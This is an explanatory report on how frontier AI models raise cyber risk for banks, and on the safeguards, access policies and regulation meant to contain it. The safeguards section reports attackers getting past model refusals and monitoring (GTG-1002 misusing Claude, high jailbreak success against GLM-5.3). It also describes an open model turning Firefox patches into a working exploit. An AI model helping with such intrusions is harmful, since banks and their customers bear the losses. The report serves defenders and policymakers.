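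AI companies are also becoming shared suppliers. Crisanto and colleagues report that an American export order led Anthropic to cut off foreign users from its two newest models on 12 June 2026, and that the government lifted the order on 1 July. A European bank that relied on one of those models to search for intruders would have lost it for 19 days. Australia's banking regulator counts such decisions by foreign governments among the risks banks must plan for.

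Most serious outages still begin without an attacker. EU financial firms reported 3,383 major technology incidents in the first annual count under the new rules, and only 10% (roughly 340) were linked to cybersecurity threats, according to Cyprus Mail's *EU authorities warn of rising cross-border ICT risks in finance* (2026). About a third of all the incidents affected more than one country, although the direct effect on customers was generally limited. The count doesn't separate out incidents that involved AI, but money spent on recovery is useful even if AI attacks never come, because it also helps banks recover from other outages.

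### How an outage becomes a shortage of money

An outage at one bank can leave other banks short of money even if nobody has stolen anything. Suppose a bank expects to receive £2 billion from other banks today and to pay them £2 billion. Its payment gateway fails, so it can't send payments, but its account at the central bank can still receive them. The other banks keep paying it, and £2 billion builds up in that account. They had planned to use the money it was due to send them for their own payments. Some will delay those payments, which leaves still more banks short.

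Something like this happened after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which damaged the Bank of New York's communications. The bank could not send many of its payments, and money piled up in its account. The Federal Reserve lent banks about $46 billion on 12 September to keep payments moving; it normally lent a tiny fraction of that.

The economists Thomas Eisenbach, Anna Kovner and Michael Junho Lee used data on American payments to estimate what would happen if a cyberattack stopped a major bank from sending payments for a day. An attack on any one of the five most active banks would, on average, leave banks holding 38% of the rest of the system's assets seriously short of reserves. The estimate assumes that other banks keep paying the attacked bank as usual. They could limit the damage by quickly stopping those payments, but if they also became afraid to pay each other, the shortage would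 spread further.

A central bank can lend to banks that are short of cash, as the Federal Reserve did in 2001. But it normally lends against collateral to banks it believes are solvent, and a bank that can't trust its ledger will struggle to show what it owns and owes. Clean records therefore help well before the bank reopens to customers. Adrian and colleagues also advise central banks to include cyberattacks in their plans for emergency lending, because payments, markets and depositors may all react faster than in past crises.

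A long enough outage could also frighten depositors into a run. The EU's three financial supervisory authorities warned that disruption could spread to the wider economy if it lasts several days or hits several institutions at once (Cyprus Mail, *EU watchdogs urge tougher AI cyber risk controls for financial sector*, 2026). Deposit insurance gives customers less reason to run if the insurer can find out how much each of them had. If the bank's own ledger is unusable, a vaulted copy may be the only quick way to find out.

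### What authorities now demand

Regulators wrote most of the relevant rules before frontier models became good at hacking. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. It requires banks that restore backups on their own systems to use equipment separate from the systems the data came from, and to reconcile their records after an incident. In Britain, banks must set a limit on how much disruption to each important service is tolerable, and since March 2025 they have had to show that they can stay within it.

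In 2026 authorities pressed banks to follow such rules faster. PYMNTS's *Banking Regulators Warn That AI Could Threaten Financial System* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Claudia Buch, who chairs the European Central Bank's supervisory board, wrote to 110 banks about AI and cybersecurity. Newsit's *ESRB*, a Greek report, says that in December the ESRB called cyber risk the leading threat to the EU's financial system as a whole, but judged the system still resilient, partly because banks have plenty of capital.

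| Source of the demand | What it asks of banks |
| --- | --- |
| DORA, since January 2025 | Keep and test backups, report major incidents and register technology suppliers |
| Joint statement by the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Treasury, May 2026 | Act on governance, vulnerabilities, suppliers, access controls, and response and recovery |
| ECB letter to 110 banks, July 2026 | Draw up a "comprehensive action plan" by the end of October |
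| EU supervisory authorities' joint statement, summer 2026 | Strengthen governance, detection and incident response |
| ESRB, December 2026 | Spend more on cybersecurity and keep services running |

Financial authorities around the world were mostly speeding up the use of existing rules instead of writing new ones for AI, according to a review by Crisanto and colleagues. The reviewers think this is sensible, because patching, access controls and tested recovery plans remain the right defences and banks mainly need to apply them faster. They would add a few requirements for banks' own AI agents, including a reliable way to stop them.

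Banks could follow the existing rules better, and new rules would do little for a bank that doesn't yet follow them. *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (Walker, 2026) reports that the ECB's latest annual review found weaknesses at 92% of lenders and gave nearly three-quarters poor scores. The poor scores are more worrying, because a supervisor can find a weakness at almost any bank.

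The main argument for going further is that one firm's failure can harm others. A bank pays for its own losses from an outage but not for all the losses it causes elsewhere, so it tends to spend too little on prevention. Adrian and colleagues argue for public intervention on these grounds, and they don't rule out a more fundamental overhaul of cyber defences within a few years. The ESRB says that no fully effective framework exists for dealing with the new risk. Any such framework would have to include AI developers, software makers and the volunteers who maintain open-source code, most of whom financial supervisors don't regulate.

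In early December, *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* (Clancy, 2026) reported calls for the authorities to develop "quick and dirty" answers and to act on poor patching by big technology companies. DORA already lets the European authorities inspect the suppliers they designate as critical and recommend changes. As a last resort, national supervisors can make banks stop using a supplier that refuses. That threat is weak when hundreds of banks have no substitute for the supplier, because carrying it out could cause the outage the supervisors want to prevent.

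New rules would therefore probably help most if they applied to these suppliers. An enforceable deadline for fixing serious flaws would help, and so would joint exercises in which a supplier and many of its client banks restore their systems in the same week. These exercises would also show whether the banks' separate recovery plans all depend on the same engineers.

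## Can AI developers keep their systems from being used this way?

AI developers can make their models much harder to misuse, but only while they control who runs them. Monitoring and bans don't work on a model that anyone can download. By late 2026 the best downloadable models were about half a year behind the best closed ones at cyber tasks, so developers' safeguards mainly give banks time to prepare.

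### From sign-up to ban

If a criminal wants a closed model to help him break into a bank, the developer's first chance to stop him is when he opens an account. An identity check keeps out people who won't prove who they are and makes it harder for banned users to come back. But it can't show what a verified customer will do later, or whether someone has stolen that customer's login.

If the criminal gets an account, the model may refuse to help. In refusal training, the developer gives the model examples of harmful requests and adjusts it until it usually declines them. This works best when a request has no legitimate purpose. But an intruder may ask for the same exploit as a tester hired by the bank, and the model often can't tell them apart.

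Developers use classifiers, separate programs that score requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. A developer can tighten a classifier without retraining the model. A stricter setting blocks more attackers, but also more people trying to repair software.

Account monitoring looks for patterns across many requests. An intrusion usually takes many requests, so even a weak detector can be useful. If it flags one harmful request in ten, and its misses are independent, an attacker has about a 0.5% chance of making 50 harmful requests without being flagged. The flag may still come too late. GTG-1002 used Claude against about 30 organisations before Anthropic cut off its access. A banned user may also open another account or switch to another company's model.

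Attackers have got past such safeguards. One of them breached nine Mexican government agencies, though Crisanto and colleagues note that Claude refused some of his requests.

There is better evidence of what the models can do than of how much misuse their safeguards prevent. The Zero Energy results, for example, come from models with their safeguards switched off (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic compared safeguards on different models in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026). Simple attempts at misuse succeeded between 64% and 100% of the time against GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, and never against safeguarded Claude models. However, Anthropic was testing its own product against a competitor's, and a determined attacker would try more than simple methods.

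### Protecting the model's files

All of these measures fail if someone steals the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that a computer needs to run the model. A thief with the weights and enough specialised hardware could run the model without classifiers or monitoring, and the developer couldn't cut off access as it can by closing a misused account.

Anthropic has set up restricted computing environments for its most sensitive weights and replaced some outside software with its own, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. Steps like these reduce the number of people and programs that can reach the weights. They protect less well against an employee whose job requires access.

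### Choosing who gets the strongest models

A developer can also release a model in stages, starting with a few users. If those users find a weakness, the developer can fix it or withdraw the model before most attackers can use it. Anthropic and OpenAI both released models in stages in 2026, but they chose the first users differently.

Anthropic chose which organisations received access, starting on 7 April with Project Glasswing, whose partners included Microsoft, Google and JPMorgan Chase. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Swift and the New York Stock Exchange were among those given access. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public and relaxed some restrictions for security workers who verified their identity under a scheme called Trusted Access for Cyber.

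By the summer the two approaches had become more alike, as the releases that Crisanto and colleagues describe show.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public model | Fable 5, with cyber safeguards | GPT-5.5, with cyber safeguards |
| Less restricted model | Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted | GPT-5.5-Cyber, about as capable as GPT-5.5 but trained to refuse less security work |
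| Who gets fewer restrictions | Defenders and infrastructure providers that Anthropic selects | Verified security users, with GPT-5.5-Cyber reserved for selected organisations that protect critical infrastructure |

OpenAI became more cautious with its next model, GPT-5.6. It first gave the model only to a small group of partners, whose names it shared with the US government. In September it said it would use Daybreak, its programme for defenders, to expand access to GPT-6 Astra and introduce looser cyber safeguards.

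A small bank is more likely to get access under OpenAI's scheme, because its security staff can apply for verification instead of waiting for Anthropic to select the bank. But the more people a developer verifies, the more likely it is that one of them is dishonest or loses control of an account. A short list of organisations is easier to monitor, but it leaves out most of the world's banks.

### The export directive of June 2026

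The US government can overrule a developer's choice of users. On 12 June, its export directive cut foreign users off from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days after their release. Officials were concerned that people could get around Fable 5's safeguards and use it to find software vulnerabilities. The Commerce Secretary later allowed 100 vetted American organisations, including banks, to use Mythos 5, while Fable 5 stayed restricted. The government lifted the order on 1 July, after Anthropic added a safeguard against the specific problem.

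So for part of that time, vetted American banks could use a version of the model with fewer safeguards, while foreign banks couldn't use either version. That policy makes sense if officials trusted the users more than the safeguards. But a bank in Frankfurt may run the same flawed software as one in New York, and attackers anywhere can exploit it.

The directive may have sped up the repair, though Anthropic might have made it anyway. The directive worked quickly because one company controlled every copy of the models, and no government could have withdrawn an open-weight model in the same way.

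### Half a year behind

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't apply classifiers to every copy, and users can often reverse the refusal training, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026).

AISI's estimate that open-weight models trail by four to seven months comes from two kinds of test. On single exercises, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On a simulated company network, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI has less confidence in the network result because it has few networks to test on. AISI may also have slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it made no special effort to get their best performance. In 2025, it measured a gap of six to ten months.

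GLM-5.3 followed in August. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses an index by the research organisation Epoch AI to place it six to seven months behind the closed models. However, the gap was smaller on one exploit-building test, where GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in 56, according to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview only four months before GLM-5.3 came out. One test is weaker evidence than a broad index, but both results fit AISI's range. If Barry's estimate of the lag holds, an open-weight equivalent of GPT-6 Astra would arrive in March or April 2027.

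A bank needs to know whether it can repair its software before open-weight models can find the flaws in it. Suppose a new closed model can find certain flaws, and open-weight models can find them *L* months after its release. In the meantime, someone has to find the flaws, the supplier has to write patches, and the bank has to test and install them. If the bank finishes *R* months after the closed model's release, and *R* is greater than *L*, attackers with open-weight models have *R* − *L* months to use the flaws.

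| Time the bank needs (*R*) | If open-weight models are 4 months behind | If they are 7 months behind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | Finished 1 month early | Finished 4 months early |
| 6 months | Exposed for 2 months | Finished 1 month early |
| 9 months | Exposed for 5 months | Exposed for 2 months |
| 12 months | Exposed for 8 months | Exposed for 5 months |

A bank that needs nine months to make repairs doesn't catch up after its two to five months of exposure, because newer models keep finding more flaws. It always has a few months' worth of unrepaired flaws that attackers can find. If its supplier has to wait two months for access to the closed model, *R* grows by two months.

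These months of warning apply only to flaws that nobody has published. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 the security fixes that Mozilla had published for Firefox but not yet sent to users. For about $1,000 in computing, the model built an attack that could read files on the computer of anyone who visited a malicious page. *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), a Russian article on the experiment, adds that the work took 12 to 48 hours and succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. A similar attempt on Google's Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing.

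An attacker would still have to lure a bank employee to the page and get from that employee's computer to something valuable. But installing patches once a month is far too slow for this kind of attack. Peter Haigh of the NCSC advises organisations to deal with vulnerabilities "within hours, not days", Infosecurity Magazine reports. Even that speed wouldn't have protected Firefox users, who had no update to install.

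Restricting a closed model may also slow the open-weight models that follow it. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers, who make the leading open-weight models, are six to seven months behind American ones in general ability, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American advances. Some of that learning depends on using released models, so delaying a public release could give defenders more time. The estimate is uncertain, because developers can also learn from published research, hired staff and stolen secrets.

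### Who should have access?

Wide access to AI tools lets more defenders and more attackers search for flaws. CSIS wants defenders of every size to have these tools, with public money for small businesses, local utilities and open-source maintainers, who can't easily pay for the work themselves. But it also supports a 30-day government review of new frontier models before release, so it doesn't favor giving everyone immediate access.

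A small bank gains more from its suppliers having access to a model than from having access itself, because it can't repair the software it buys. It could still use a model to find misconfigured servers and forgotten systems, which its suppliers may never check.

Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in the autumn that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview had been open-weight from April. GLM-5.3 had reached about the same level, and more than a month after its release he saw little public evidence of change. Many serious vulnerabilities then came to light in what some called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), he admits to being nervous about his claim but largely stands by it. He points out that an exploit is only one part of an attack, and thinks open models help balance offence and defence.

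His comparison leaves out the time defenders had to prepare. They had been using Mythos Preview for months when GLM-5.3 arrived, so an open release in April would have met weaker defences. But maintainers had patched few of the open-source flaws that Anthropic found, so that head start probably doesn't explain all of the calm. Some victims may also not have noticed their intruders yet.

The best argument for restricting access therefore holds only for a time. Giving software makers and shared suppliers the model first protects many banks at once, including those without access. Once attackers can download an equally capable model, keeping the closed one from small banks protects nobody. Developers would do better to give verified staff at those banks access some months before that happens. Until they have access, the banks depend on a few companies to decide who counts as a defender, and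 on one government not to overrule those decisions.

### Pauses and delays

KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists tests in 2026 during which agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta entered outside systems. Safeguards aimed at customers offered little protection, because developers often switch them off in tests to measure what a model can do. The developers also had to control their own use of the models.

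OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August and announced a wider pause in late September. It also halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September after its researchers raised safety concerns. But by the start of December, AISI had tested a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for developers to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up (Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier*). On 30 November he announced that the company would delay the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. He said no particular incident had prompted the delay (Ortutay (2026), *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model*). Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the start moved from November to January. Anthropic is moving well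 over 100 employees to security, alignment (making models behave as people intend) and monitoring.

Some press reports confused this delay with other measures in the same essay. Anthropic had also paused the general release of some new models because its misuse classifiers weren't good enough, and had limited its own employees' use of one model while it strengthened its controls. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei on both. The company will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help make later ones more capable.

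For a bank, the release pause matters most in the short run, because it keeps stronger models from attackers until the classifiers improve. The training delay affects only a future model. The extra security work could help sooner if it prevents the theft of a current model's weights.

None of this binds other developers. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law that would require risk assessments, independent testing and limits on the pace of development. Johnson reports that Amodei would rather block the training or release of models that lack adequate safeguards than limit computing power for AI research, because blocking them rewards companies for making models safer. An American law would still not apply to open-weight models released in China.

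### What outsiders can check

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the training delay happened. The company alone set the original date and will decide when its security is good enough. The blogger still believes there was some delay, because Anthropic's share prospectus of 26 October had already mentioned one of more than a month, and a false statement there could have legal consequences. The prospectus is reasonable evidence of a delay, but it doesn't show whether six weeks of work made the weights any safer.

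Outside evaluators could check more. Anthropic has given what it calls "employee-like access" to METR, the consulting firm Accenture, and SecureBio, which studies biological risks. These evaluators might be able to see whether the company keeps to its 14-day wait or lets a restricted model run more widely than it says. How much the public learns will depend on what they are free to publish.

Refusals and classifiers are easier to test, because a researcher can send a model harmful requests and count how many it answers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, and found that its safeguards didn't block exploit development or offensive operations. The developer of a closed model can change its safeguards at any time, so a good result may soon be out of date.

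Account monitoring is much harder to judge from outside. Anthropic's study covered 832 malicious users, but nobody knows how many others it missed. The monitoring was excellent if it missed only a few, but it caught fewer than one in ten if it missed 8,000. Evidence from victims could help narrow this down, since investigators sometimes find prompts or tools that identify the model an intruder used. The model's developer could then check whether it had flagged the intruder's account before the attack, and publish how often it had done so across such cases.
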